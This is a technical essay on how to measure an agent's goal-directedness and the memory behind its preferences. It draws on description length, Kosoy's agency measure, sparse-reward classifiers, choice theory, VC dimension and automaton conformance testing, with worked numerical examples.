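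Real agents also make mistakes, so a hypothesis about an agent's preferences will rarely fit everything the agent does. A two-part code allows for this by describing the behavior with a hypothesis followed by a list of the cases it gets wrong. The shorter the two parts are in total, the better the hypothesis scores.

In the earlier example, the policy has 1,000 base states and 4 actions. Suppose a memory and a utility that together take 300 bits predict the agent's action correctly in all but 20 states. Each exception takes about 10 bits to identify the state and 2 bits to give the action, so the exceptions take 240 bits and the total is 540. The deviation flag has no exceptions, but it takes 2,000 bits plus the few lines that define it. The imperfect hypothesis therefore has the shorter two-part code, and the flag's code is slightly longer than a plain list of the agent's actions.

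### One budget for memory and utility

A limit on the description length of the memory alone would be easy to evade. A full diary could replace the flag, and its update rule, "write down everything that happens", is very short. The utility could then assign 1 if every action in the diary matches the policy and 0 otherwise, which moves the 2,000 bits from the memory to the utility. A limit on the description length of the utility alone also fails, because the flag's utility is trivial and all the complexity is in the memory.

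Measuring the joint description length of memory and utility solves this problem. It also avoids double-counting anything they share, such as a definition of a room.

The agent's beliefs can contain complexity too. An agent might have a simple utility, such as wanting to avoid disaster, and believe that any departure from one particular policy leads to disaster. Following that policy is then optimal given its beliefs, and the 2,000 bits are now in those beliefs. If an observer can freely choose the agent's beliefs when explaining its behavior, the budget has to include them.

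Even with a joint budget, limiting the description length of the preference is close to limiting the description length of the policy, because the two lengths are nearly equal. The flag, like Shah's construction, adds only a few lines to the policy, so the shortest preference that explains a policy is at most slightly longer than the policy. Conversely, in a finite world whose workings are known, a short program can work backwards from the end to find the best action in every state for any given utility. If the utility leaves no ties, the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the utility.

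A robot that twitches at every step will therefore pass, as it did under the simpler limits. Description length alone can exclude arbitrary behavior, but it can't show that an agent's goals explain its behavior better than a list of habits would.

### Kosoy's comparison with other policies

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a research program for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, proposed a measure that does try to separate goals from habits. It compares the complexity of a utility function with the complexity of the policies that do at least as well by it. For a policy *π*, the calculation is:

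1. Choose a utility function *U* and a set of initial beliefs *M*.
2. Consider every policy *π′* whose expected utility, according to *U* and *M*, is at least as high as that of *π*. Find the one with the lowest complexity *K(π′)*.
3. Subtract *K(U, M)*, the joint complexity of the utility and the beliefs.
4. Do this for every *U* and *M*, and take the largest result (strictly, the least upper bound).

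In symbols,

*g(π) = max over U, M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)]*

The beliefs are always a Solomonoff prior, which covers every environment a computer could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. *M* is the universal computer that runs these programs, so the choice of *M* determines which environments count as simple.

Suppose that, for some utility and beliefs that together take 300 bits, no policy shorter than 5,000 bits does as well as the agent's. The agent then scores at least 4,700, the difference between the two. The deviation flag gives a score of about zero at most, because its utility is about as complex as *π*, and *π* is itself one of the policies that do well enough. The twitching robot now fails too, because a computable policy can't score appreciably more than its own complexity, and the robot's program is tiny.

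Kosoy interprets *g* as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. A random table of 2,000 bits should therefore score close to zero, since only its own flag explains it. Kosoy expects that most policies are not agentic, but it is still a conjecture that randomly generated policies score low on average. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent that maximizes expected utility under a Solomonoff prior, scores infinity because no computable policy does as well.

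If a finite automaton with *n* states can carry out a policy, the policy's complexity is at most of order *n* log *n*, because the automaton's transition table grows at that rate when the set of input symbols is fixed. The same bound applies to the policy's score. It is an open problem whether any finite automaton comes close to this bound.

A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that a very strong optimizer can have a very short description. A program can approximate AIXI to a degree set by a single number, and some enormous numbers have short descriptions, for example using a fast-growing function. The resulting policy pursues its utility extremely well but scores low because it is simple. Similarly, a program that plays perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end is short, although no computer could ever finish running it.

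Kosoy agreed, and replied that the measure was a toy model and that a realistic version would have to account for computation. One way to do this is to add the logarithms of running time and storage to the length of the program. Searching through all strings of *n* bits then adds about as much to the total as writing *n* bits into the program. The total for the perfect chess program becomes extremely large, and a policy that plays well and runs quickly can score highly for having a goal as simple as checkmate.

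*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a similar reason for counting computation: even an environment with a short description can take a lot of work to predict. It defines work-bounded complexity as the length of the shortest extra input that an agent needs to reach a required level of performance within a fixed budget of work. A limit on memory could likewise count a memory as simple only if a short program can update it quickly.

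Kosoy's utilities range over entire histories, so an agent can score highly for pursuing a goal that depends on everything it has done. The score therefore doesn't show whether the preference concerns states or histories. To find the role of memory, one has to write *U* as an augmentation plus a utility over the augmented states, and ask how much of *K(U)* the augmentation accounts for.

That requires knowing *U*, and a high score may not identify it. Kosoy conjectured that for an AIXI-like agent, any two utilities that explain its policy would be equivalent up to local rescaling. The conjecture is false as stated, because setting the utility to zero after an action the agent never takes leaves its policy just as optimal. Kosoy still thinks a weaker version may be true, and disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann, who argued that attributing a utility to an agent from its behavior alone is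 essentially impossible.

### Sparse rewards in place of short descriptions

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed a related definition that they could estimate in practice. They ask how much more likely a policy is to come from optimizing a reward than from chance. There are three ways of generating policies:

- Uniform policy sampling picks each action at random.
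- Uniform reward sampling assigns a random reward to every transition and then finds a policy that is optimal, or nearly so.
- Uniform sparsity sampling assigns rewards to only some of the transitions before finding such a policy.

A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probability under one method of generating policies to its probability under a less goal-directed method. Reward sparsity is used as a proxy for simplicity, on the grounds that specifying rewards for a few transitions takes a shorter description than specifying them for all transitions.

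These probabilities are hard to calculate directly, because there are too many reward functions to go through and a tiny change in a reward can change which policy is optimal. Xu and Rivera instead generate equal numbers of policies by two methods and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier assigns probability *p* to the more goal-directed method, Bayes' rule gives a goal-directedness score of *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 9, and 0.5 gives a neutral score of 1.

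The experiment used 10,000 small, randomly generated decision processes, each with 10 states, 4 actions and a way to stay put in every state. Classifiers could distinguish optimized policies from random ones, and the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed put. Optimized policies did so less often and moved through states with more onward options. But the same classifiers, using the same features, could not distinguish policies optimized for sparse rewards from policies optimized for arbitrary ones. Because that is the comparison that isolates simplicity, the experiment provides little evidence on whether sparsity works as a substitute for it.

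Xu and Rivera also trained copies of a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on mathematics problems, with a training signal from one random token per sequence, from ten, or from all of them. A classifier that read the models' internal activations put the three kinds of model in the right order, even on problems it had not been trained on, so it could evidently detect how sparse the training signal had been. The experiment doesn't establish that the models with sparser signals had simpler goals.

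Sparsity also depends on fixing the state description beforehand. Suppose the process finishes in one of two end states, depending on whether the deviation flag is still 1. A reward on just one of them makes the policy optimal. No non-trivial reward could be sparser, but the update rule still contains 2,000 bits of policy.

### Goal-directedness without description length

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, that does not use description length. The measure is how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it is optimizing a given utility function than by guessing at random.

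For each level of expected utility that an agent could attain, the prediction is the most random policy that attains it. These predictions range from a completely random agent to a perfect optimizer, without assuming anything else about how the agent behaves. The score comes from the prediction that fits best.

In their example, a mouse goes toward a piece of cheese 80 percent of the time and away from it otherwise. The best prediction assigns these same probabilities, and its average log-probability is −0.50, using natural logarithms. Assigning 50 percent to each direction gives −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options.

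In terms of a two-part code, this score measures how much the hypothesis shortens the description of the behavior, but leaves out the length of the hypothesis itself. A score of 0.19 is a saving of about 0.28 bits per decision, or about 280 bits over 1,000 such decisions. That would justify a utility function that takes 50 bits to describe, but not one that takes 2,000.

Since complexity carries no penalty, something else has to exclude the deviation flag. MacDermott and colleagues choose which variables the utility may depend on, and they leave out the agent's own actions. They acknowledge that if the class of utilities is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, and they mention penalizing complex utilities as the alternative. The deviation flag summarizes the agent's actions, so admitting it as a variable would reintroduce the problem.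 Their approach therefore works well for a utility over base states, but each added memory needs its own justification.

In one of their experiments, which used no penalty, an agent in a small grid had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. As the researchers widened the region from one square to four, the task became easier and the agent's measured goal-directedness toward the true reward fell. But when they searched for the best-fitting utility, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of just those squares predicted its behavior better than the true reward did.

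In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) regard this kind of ambiguity as a basic problem for both maximum entropy goal-directedness and Xu and Rivera's classifiers. They ask how one could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it within a certain time. One can always add another condition to a goal. They also argue that the calculations become intractable when several agents respond to one another, and they conclude that we can't objectively measure goal-directedness, only how well a formal model of a system fits that system.

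Part of this objection can be met by using a two-part code. The time limit takes extra bits to state, so it belongs in the hypothesis only if the improvement in predictions saves more bits than that. This helps only if the observer has seen situations where the two goals require different actions. The observer also still has to choose the variables, and Rajcic and Søgaard seem to be right about that.

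Evaluations of language models mostly avoid these problems by fixing the goal in advance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities, on a scale from 0 for random performance to 1 for full goal-directedness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measures how often an agent's moves through a grid match the optimal policy for reaching a known target. Neither evaluation needs a measure of simplicity, because neither involves searching for a utility function that fits the agent's behaviour. For the same reason, neither could reveal that an agent was pursuing some other goal that depended on its history.

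### What one can actually compute

| Measure | Exact calculation | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Memory size | Fast, for a known finite automaton | The observer has to infer the automaton |
| Transition table length | Immediate, once the automaton is known | Overstates the complexity of regular memories |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Impossible in general | Any program found gives an upper bound |
| Kosoy's measure | Impossible in general | No general method of approximation |
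| Xu and Rivera's ratio | Feasible only for very small decision processes | A trained classifier estimates it |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness, known utility | An algorithm converges on the answer | Becomes expensive in large environments |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness, unknown utility | No guarantee of finding the best utility | The search gives a lower bound |

Kosoy's measure is harder to approximate than Kolmogorov complexity because it subtracts one complexity from another. A shorter description of the utility raises the score for a given *U* and *M*, while a shorter policy that does equally well lowers it. Since we can only find upper bounds on both complexities, we can't tell how far the difference is from its true value. To measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, the researcher must be able to run different policies in the environment, because records of what one agent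 did are not enough.

For a test of memory, the practical option is to replace the general programming language with a restricted format, such as transition tables, in which one can list and check every description up to a given length. With transition tables, the shortest description is computable, at least for small memories, and a single limit in bits can cover both memory and utility. The drawback is that what counts as simple depends on the format. The counter modulo 1,024 takes 10,240 bits in a plain table but might take only a few dozen in a format with built-in counters, so one has to choose the format before a limit in bits means anything.

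## Setting the limit and working out what it rules out

After choosing a format, the observer has to set the limit before looking at the agent's behavior. Any finite record of behavior can be fitted with some finite amount of memory, so if the observer can raise the limit afterwards, the claim never fails.

Suppose an agent sees the same signal at five successive steps, and each time it either presses a button (1) or doesn't (0). There are 32 possible records. A controller is a device with a fixed number of memory states, whose table gives an action and a next memory state for each signal it might receive. Some records are beyond any controller of a given size:

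| Memory states allowed | Records that fit | Records ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 30 |
| 2 | 6 | 26 |
| 3 | 18 | 14 |
| 4 | 30 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 |

With one memory state, the agent must take the same action at every step. With two, it can also alternate, or switch after the first step and then keep to the new action. Four memory states rule out only 00001 and 11110, because an agent that takes one action four times and then switches has to count to five. Five memory states allow every sequence, since the memory can count the steps and the table can list an action for each.

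The claim that two memory states are enough therefore rules out 26 records, while the claim that some finite number is enough rules out none. If the agent produces 00101 and the observer then raises the limit from two to three, the observer has measured the agent's memory without testing any claim about it.

### Counting the policies within a limit

Now let the signal be 0 or 1 at each of the five steps, with the agent acting after it sees each one. There are two possible signal sequences by the first action, four by the second, and so on, which makes 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 decision points. With two actions available at each, there are 2^62 policies, or about 4.6 billion billion. (This leaves out situations that could arise only if the agent departed from its own policy. Otherwise the policy and the signals determine its earlier actions, so those add no decision points.)

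The table of a controller with *k* memory states has 2*k* entries, one for each combination of a memory state and a signal. Each entry names one of *k* next memory states and one of two actions. The number of controllers is therefore

*k*^(2*k*) · 2^(2*k*),

and they can't produce more policies than that.

| Memory states | Policies, at most | Share of all policies, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 in 2^60 |
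| 2 | 256 | 1 in 2^54 |
| 4 | 2^24 (about 17 million) | 1 in 2^38 (about 275 billion) |
| 8 | 2^64 | No restriction |

A limit of eight memory states excludes nearly every policy, even though the bound for eight states is larger than the total number of policies. The bound is too high because it counts the same behavior many times: one can relabel the seven memory states other than the starting one in 5,040 ways without changing what the agent does. Correcting for this shows that controllers with up to eight memory states produce fewer than 1 in 1,200 of the policies.

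A limit of 19 memory states certainly rules nothing out, because the agent never needs more than 19 in total. Recording every earlier signal takes at most 1, 2, 4 and 8 states before the first four actions. Before the last action, 4 states are enough, because there are only four ways to respond to one final signal.

The count for description length is simpler. There are 2^*i* strings of *i* bits, so at most 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^*L* = 2^(*L*+1) − 1 policies have descriptions of *L* bits or fewer. A limit of 20 bits allows at most about two million policies, or one in two trillion of all policies. A plain list of the agent's actions takes 62 bits, so a limit of 62 excludes nothing in a language that allows such lists. A limit of 61 excludes at least one policy in any language.

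This count is the same in every language, but the language determines which policies pass. An observer who chose the language after seeing the behavior could describe that behavior in one bit.

A limit of four memory states and a limit of 24 bits allow similar numbers of policies (at most 2^24 and just under 2^25, respectively), but not all the same ones. For example, "press only at the fifth step" has a short description in any reasonable language but needs five memory states.

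### How much of the limit concerns preferences

These counts apply to policies, but the limit is meant to apply to preferences. The deviation flag adds at most one memory state to those the policy already uses, so a limit of *K* memory states on preferences allows every policy that needs *K* − 1 or fewer.

Conversely, if a policy is strictly optimal under a final-state utility with *K* memory states, a controller with *K* memory states and a clock can carry it out. Strictly optimal means that, as long as the agent has kept to its policy, any other action would lower its expected utility. By backward induction, the best action depends only on the base state, the memory state and the time left, and since there are no ties, the agent must take that action.

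If the base state already shows the time, the clock adds no memory states. The smallest strict preference that explains a policy with *M* memory states then needs either *M* or *M* + 1 of them.

In the house with two doors, one agent always enters Room A and another always goes straight on. Both have *M* = 1 because they can see which door they are at, but the first agent's preference needs one memory state and the second's needs two. The limit adds only this possible extra memory state to what one could learn by measuring the memory behind the behavior, so it mainly tests how much memory the behavior needs.

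The limit still rules out many policies. In the five-step example, suppose the base state shows the current signal and the step number. A limit of two memory states on strict preferences admits the 1,024 policies that depend only on those two things. In total, it admits at most 2^32 policies, or about one in a billion of all possible policies.

The result depends on several assumptions. The base state must contain everything that helps predict the next signal, or the agent will also need memory for its beliefs. If the base state doesn't include the time, a policy can need many more memory states than the preference behind it.

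Ties matter most because, if the observer allows them everywhere, one memory state and a uniform utility explain every policy. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) addresses the same difficulty in experiments where a person chooses between pairs of options. Its main remedy is to assume local strictness, which means that if a person finds one option at least as good as another, they strictly prefer some option close to the first over some option close to the second. With only a few discrete states there may be no close options, so the observer has to exclude ties directly.

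One could also require the agent to have strict preferences after it has departed from its policy. The flag would not meet this requirement, because the agent is indifferent once the flag has fallen to 0. A count of departures would meet it, with each departure lowering the final utility by 1. But for a policy with *M* memory states, counting over *T* steps can take up to *M*(*T* + 1) memory states, or 12 for two memory states and five steps. The stronger requirement makes the limit harder to meet, but to check it the observer has to make the agent depart from its policy and see what it does next.

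### Counting rankings instead of memory states

Economists have studied a similar limit, with menus in place of histories. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, considered a person who chooses one option from every possible menu drawn from *N* options. A single ranking explains these choices only if removing unchosen options from a menu never changes the choice. In an example they take from Luce and Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the alternative is steak, but orders steak when the menu also includes frog's legs, perhaps because frog's legs suggest a good kitchen. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

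If each menu could have its own ranking, rankings could explain any choices. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose counting the fewest rankings needed to explain the choices. Each ranking applies in certain circumstances, which they compare to a state of the world. Adding that state to the description of the options makes the choices consistent. Adding a memory state does the same for choices that depend on history.

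Explaining a person's choices among *N* options never takes more than *N* − 1 rankings. If *b* is an option the person doesn't choose from the full menu, it is enough to have one ranking for each other option, with that option first and *b* second. When the person chooses an option other than *b*, the ranking headed by that option explains the choice. When the person chooses *b*, the menu must lack some other option *x*, and the ranking headed by *x* puts *b* above everything else on the menu.

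As *N* grows, the share of choice functions that need all *N* − 1 rankings approaches 100 percent. The proof works like this:

1. Suppose *N* − 2 rankings are enough. One can arrange them so that no two have the same first option, so at least two options, *a* and *b*, never come first.
2. Choose the names so that *a* is above *b* in at most half of the rankings. Let *T* be the set of options that come first in those rankings.
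3. The person can then never choose *a* from a menu that contains *a*, *b* and all of *T*. In the rankings where *a* beats *b*, the first option is on the menu and beats *a*. In the other rankings, *b* beats *a*.
4. There are at least 2^((*N*−2)/2) such menus. Someone choosing at random is very unlikely to avoid *a* on all of them, even allowing for all the ways to pick *a*, *b* and *T*.

For 20 options, the bound in the proof implies that 18 rankings are enough for fewer than 2 in 1,000 choice functions. A limit of two or three rankings therefore rules out almost all the ways a person could choose among them.

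*Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) interprets the same theorem less favorably, concluding that the number needed is not much use for telling choice functions apart, since nearly all of them on a large set need the maximum. This is a fair objection to using the number to sort arbitrary behavior, but it doesn't apply to a low limit fixed in advance, which has more content the more choice functions it rules out.

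However, the number of rankings is a poor guide to simplicity. "Always take the second-best option" and "always take the middle option" (on menus with an odd number of options) are both one-line rules. With 1,024 options, the second-best rule needs 10 rankings, but the middle rule needs more than 832. Counting memory states similarly made a counter look more complicated than an arbitrary policy with a flag.

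Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is crude. The explanation of the diner's choices is appealing partly because it is so easy to say when each ranking applies, but counting rankings ignores how easy that is. Counting memory states has the same flaw, which is why the deviation flag can meet a limit on their number.

They also concede that their method uses only information about the choices themselves. If someone takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy, the right response, as the economist Amartya Sen argued, is to include greediness in the description of the options. They would do this even if a few rankings already fitted the choices. Similarly, a small memory doesn't show that the observer chose the right base state.

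The smallest number of rankings can also be hard to find. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007) proved in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* that the general problem is NP-complete. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) assesses such models by their permissiveness as well as their explanatory power, and when several versions of a model fit, it favors those closest to ordinary rational choice.

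### How much evidence a test needs

Even a limit that excludes nearly every policy can be hard to refute if the observer sees the agent only in uninformative situations. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how much evidence is enough to avoid this problem.

Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, use a story about Alice, a theorist, and Bob, a journal editor, to explain when an experiment can refute a theory. Alice reports an experiment that confirms her theory. Bob suspects that she picked questions for which any answers would have fit the theory. A theory shatters a set of questions if it can accommodate every possible combination of answers, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. If Alice asked more questions than the VC dimension, some combination of answers would have refuted her theory, whichever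 questions she picked.

In the five-step example, the questions are decision points. Two memory states shatter the four decision points at the second step, because the memory can record the first signal and the table can then assign any action to each pair of signals. An observer who watches only the second step therefore can't refute a limit of two memory states.

The VC dimension of a class of policies is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of policies in it. Kjos-Hanssen, Felix and colleagues (2020) use this basic bound in their calculations in *VC-dimensions of nondeterministic finite automata for words of equal length*. The VC dimension is therefore at most 8 for two memory states and 24 for four. Any nine decision points could refute a limit of two states, and two runs with different first signals cover ten if the observer can reset the agent's memory between runs. Any 25 decision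 points could refute a limit of four, and seven runs can cover them.

These numbers assume the least helpful choice of decision points. A good choice can do much better. For the agent with the button, five steps with a constant signal could refute a limit of four if the agent produced 00001.

Ishigami and Tani proved in *The VC-Dimensions of Finite Automata with N States* that deterministic automata with at most *n* states and *k* input symbols have a VC dimension of about (*k* − 1) *n* log2 *n* when *n* is large. With two symbols and 1,000 states, that is roughly 10,000. For automata that ignore the order of their inputs, such as a machine for visiting rooms in any order, the VC dimension is only about *n*. For nondeterministic automata, which can have several possible next states, it grows with the square of *n*. An observer therefore has to specify the type of machine as well as its size.

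Without a limit on size, the VC dimension is infinite. Kjos-Hanssen and colleagues show this even for a single input symbol, where a machine can tell inputs apart only by their length. A large enough machine can count the symbols, just as it can count the button presses, and give any answer at each length.

Basu and Echenique calculated the VC dimension of three theories of choice under uncertainty, for an agent that is neutral toward risk:

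| Theory | How the agent judges an option | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | By its average payoff under one probability distribution | The number of possible states of the world |
| Choquet expected utility | With weights on events that need not add up like probabilities | Grows exponentially with the number of states |
| Max–min expected utility | By its worst average payoff under a set of distributions | 2 for two states, infinite for three or more |

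With ten states of the world, 11 questions are enough to make expected utility refutable. Choquet expected utility needs more than 250 questions with ten states and more than 180,000 with twenty. With three or more states, no number of questions is guaranteed to be enough for max–min expected utility, because Alice could always have picked a set of questions that the theory shatters.

Max–min expected utility becomes testable if one limits how complicated the set of distributions can be. If the set is a polytope (a shape with flat sides) with at most a fixed number of corners, the VC dimension is finite. Limiting the number of memory states also makes the VC dimension finite for preferences over histories. Counting parameters isn't a reliable substitute, since some models have only one parameter but an infinite VC dimension, as Basu and Echenique note.

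A preference can depend on a whole history and still be easy to test. Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, considered agents that choose between plans with payoffs over *T* periods and value each plan by a weighted sum of its payoffs. If the weights are unrestricted, the VC dimension is between *T* − 1 and *T* + 1. If the weights follow one of the standard formulas for discounting the future, the VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of *T*. These agents care about the entire sequence of payoffs, but a moderate number of choices could refute the theory. A claim about preferences gets its content from restricting the set of possible preferences, and requiring them to concern states is only one way to do that.

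### Penalizing larger memories

Instead of fixing a limit, an observer can allow a memory of any size but demand more evidence for a larger one. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) does this for automata by assigning a weight of 2^(−*n*) to those with *n* states. Suppose an automaton with *n* states makes some proportion of errors on *m* observations. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, its error rate on new cases differs from this by at most

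*C* · √([*σn*(log *n* + 1) + log(1/*δ*)] / *m*),

where *σ* is the number of input symbols and *C* is a constant. The guarantee covers automata of every size at once, so the observer can choose *n* after seeing the data.

A larger memory weakens the guarantee. Unless *δ* is extremely small, going from two states to eight requires about seven or eight times as many observations to keep the same guarantee. A perfect fit is therefore only weak evidence for a machine that was enlarged until it fit every observation.

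The guarantee requires the observations to be independent. Separate runs of an agent may be independent if the observer resets the agent each time, but successive steps within a run usually aren't.

### Checking that a pass is informative

Even if an agent could have failed a test, passing it is weak evidence when random behavior could easily have passed too. Suppose the agent with the button produces 01010, which fits within a limit of two memory states. Someone flipping a coin at each step would produce one of the six records that fit within that limit 19 percent of the time. After 20 steps with a constant signal, only six records still fit, and the chance falls to about 1 in 175,000.

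*How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) shows how misleading a score can be without this comparison. Seror asked whether a few simple rules could account for people's choices between lotteries. He used eight rules, such as choosing the lottery with the better worst outcome or the one with the higher most likely payoff. Each choice is assigned to one of the rules that recommended it, so that the choices are concentrated as heavily as possible on a few rules. The index is the sum of the squares of the rules' shares of the choices, so it equals 1 if one rule covers everything and 0.5 if two rules cover half each.

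In the largest dataset, 686 people made an average of 517 choices each. Their average index was 0.545, which corresponds to fewer than two rules per person. This is not strong evidence of simplicity, because two of the eight rules are "always choose the left option" and "always choose the right option". Together they cover any possible record, and on their own they would produce an average index of about 0.52. People's indexes exceeded their own floors by an average of 0.028.

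To see who did better than chance, Seror shuffled each person's choices among the lotteries, keeping the number of times they chose the left option the same. For about a third of the people, the index was not significantly higher for their actual choices than for the shuffled ones.

Seror also fitted standard models of risky choice to each person and used them to simulate new choices. At the 5 percent significance level, 61.5 percent of people had a higher index than cumulative prospect theory could explain, and 52.9 percent had a higher one than BEAST, a leading predictive model, could explain. The 61.5 percent figure fell to 23 percent when Seror also allowed for chance variation in the lotteries people faced. In another dataset, a model in which people judge payoffs against a personal reference point accounted for the index of all but 1.4 percent of people. An index above chance therefore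 shows that the choices have structure, but not necessarily that people follow the rules in the list.

An observer can check a limit on memory in the same way:

1. Fix the base state and the limit, and see whether the agent's record fits.
2. Shuffle the agent's actions among the steps, leaving the signals where they were, and see whether the new record fits.
3. Repeat this many times. The more often shuffled records fit, the less the agent's pass means.

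The record 01010 has two presses and three non-presses, which can occur in ten orders. Only the agent's own order fits a limit of two, so a shuffled record passes 10 percent of the time.

Shuffled behavior is still a weak comparison. A stronger one would use simulated agents whose behavior depends on more of the past than the limit allows, and count how many pass the test when given the same signals. Some will pass because the test ends before their memory matters. For example, an agent that presses the button only at the fifth step seems to have no memory if the observer stops after four.

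Seror's method for choosing rules also suggests a way to choose a limit from data without making the test too easy to pass. Adding rules can only raise the index, just as adding memory states can only improve the fit. So Seror picked the best small set of rules using half of the people and evaluated it on the other half, over 100 random splits. The best pair of rules, together with the two left–right rules, preserved 71 percent of the excess among people not used in the selection. An observer could set the memory limit using half of an agent's runs and test it on the rest.

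## Estimating memory size from an agent's behavior

To test an agent against a limit, an observer has to estimate how much memory its behavior requires. A finite experiment can show that the agent needs at least a certain number of memory states, but the observer can rule out a need for more only by making an assumption about memory that the experiment hasn't revealed.

### Lower bounds from separated histories

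Suppose a robot feeds a fish every third time a bell rings, and the base state includes only the time and whether the bell is ringing. An observer runs the robot through three histories, in which the bell rings zero, one and two times before noon. The observer then rings the bell three more times, on the same schedule in each history.

| Bells before noon | First bell after noon | Second bell | Third bell |
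|---|---|---|---|
| None | Waits | Waits | Feeds |
| One | Waits | Feeds | Waits |
| Two | Feeds | Waits | Waits |

Any two rows differ somewhere, although the base state at noon and the later bells were the same in all three cases. If an agent behaves differently after two histories when the same continuation follows, those histories need different memory states, as Larrauri and Bloem (2022) prove for automata in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*. The robot therefore needs at least three memory states. An observer who rang the bell only once after noon would have found just two, because the robot behaves the same after the histories with no bells and one bell until the second bell after noon.

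The observer has to separate every pair to get a bound of three this way. But a set of histories can need more memory states than the number of histories in its largest pairwise separated group. Suppose five histories are arranged in a circle, and the observer has separated each one only from its two neighbors. No three of them are pairwise separated, yet two memory states aren't enough, because alternating two states around a circle of five puts some pair of neighbors in the same state.

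If the agent randomizes, the observer has to compare probabilities. Suppose an agent presses a button in 60 of 100 runs after one history and in 40 of 100 runs after another. If the true probabilities were equal, a gap that large would occur in about one of 200 comparisons. But an observer who compares 1,000 pairs of histories should expect about five such gaps by chance, and so needs stronger evidence for each pair.

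The bound is on the memory behind the agent's behavior, and it applies to strict preferences only under the earlier assumptions about the base state.

### Upper bounds and conformance testing

After a hundred bells, the robot might start feeding the fish on every fourth bell, and an experiment that ended before then could not detect this. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) makes the same point about any finite set of tests. If the longest test has *N* inputs, a machine can behave as expected for *N* inputs and differently after that.

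Conformance testing, which engineers use to check whether a machine they can't look inside behaves like a known model, deals with this by assuming a maximum number of extra states. The classic technique is the W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii developed independently. As Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026) explain in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, each test joins three sequences:

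1. A sequence that brings the model to one of its states. The tests together must cover every state.
2. Any sequence of up to *k* + 1 inputs, where *k* is the number of extra states that the tester allows for.
3. A sequence that helps to tell the model's states apart.

Suppose an agent sees red and green signals, and the observer's model is that it presses a button exactly when the previous signal was red. The agent starts in one of the model's two memory states, and a red signal moves it to the other. The observer can tell the states apart with a single green signal, because the agent presses the button in only one of them. If we leave out tests that are the beginning of longer ones, the W-method needs 3 · 2^*k* tests.

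With no extra states, there are three tests: green–green, red–green–green and red–red–green. If an agent has at most two memory states and responds to all three as the model predicts, it will always match the model. Each extra state doubles the number of tests.

| Memory states the agent might have | Extra states | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 12 | 10 | 3,072 |
| 22 | 20 | 3,145,728 |
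| 64 | 62 | About 14 billion billion |

A limit of 64 states may leave room for only a few yes-or-no variables. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional variable can double the number of states, so five hidden bits are enough to turn 2 states into 64.

For a model with *n* states and *σ* possible inputs, the W-method needs on the order of *n*² · *σ*^(*k*+1) tests, where *k* is the maximum number of extra states the agent may have. Larrauri and Bloem note that later methods often do better in practice but can't remove the exponential factor in the worst case. Edward Moore's example of a combination lock shows why. An agent could follow the model except in runs that begin with one particular sequence of 20 signals, after which it stops pressing the button. There are about a million such sequences, and nothing else in the agent's behavior indicates which one to try.

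Vaandrager and Melse limit where the extra states can be instead of how many there are. They assume that every state can be reached by one of the sequences from step 1 followed by at most *k* further inputs, and they prove that several standard methods, including the W-method, remain reliable under this assumption. In the example, the 3,072 tests for *k* = 10 then cover agents with up to 3,071 memory states instead of 12. The assumption is reasonable if hidden memory would affect behavior soon after a familiar situation, but it rules out the 20-signal lock without testing for it.

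### Learning from a fixed record

When an observer has only logs of an agent's past behavior and can't choose tests, the natural estimate of the agent's memory size is the size of the smallest automaton that reproduces the logs. Gold proved in 1978 that finding this automaton is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm finds it quickly in every case. *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (2022) notes that Gold stated the relevant results for Mealy machines, which give an output after each input, much as an agent acts after each signal. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) proved in *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String* that the problem remains NP-complete even when all the data are prefixes of one string, which is similar to having one long log.

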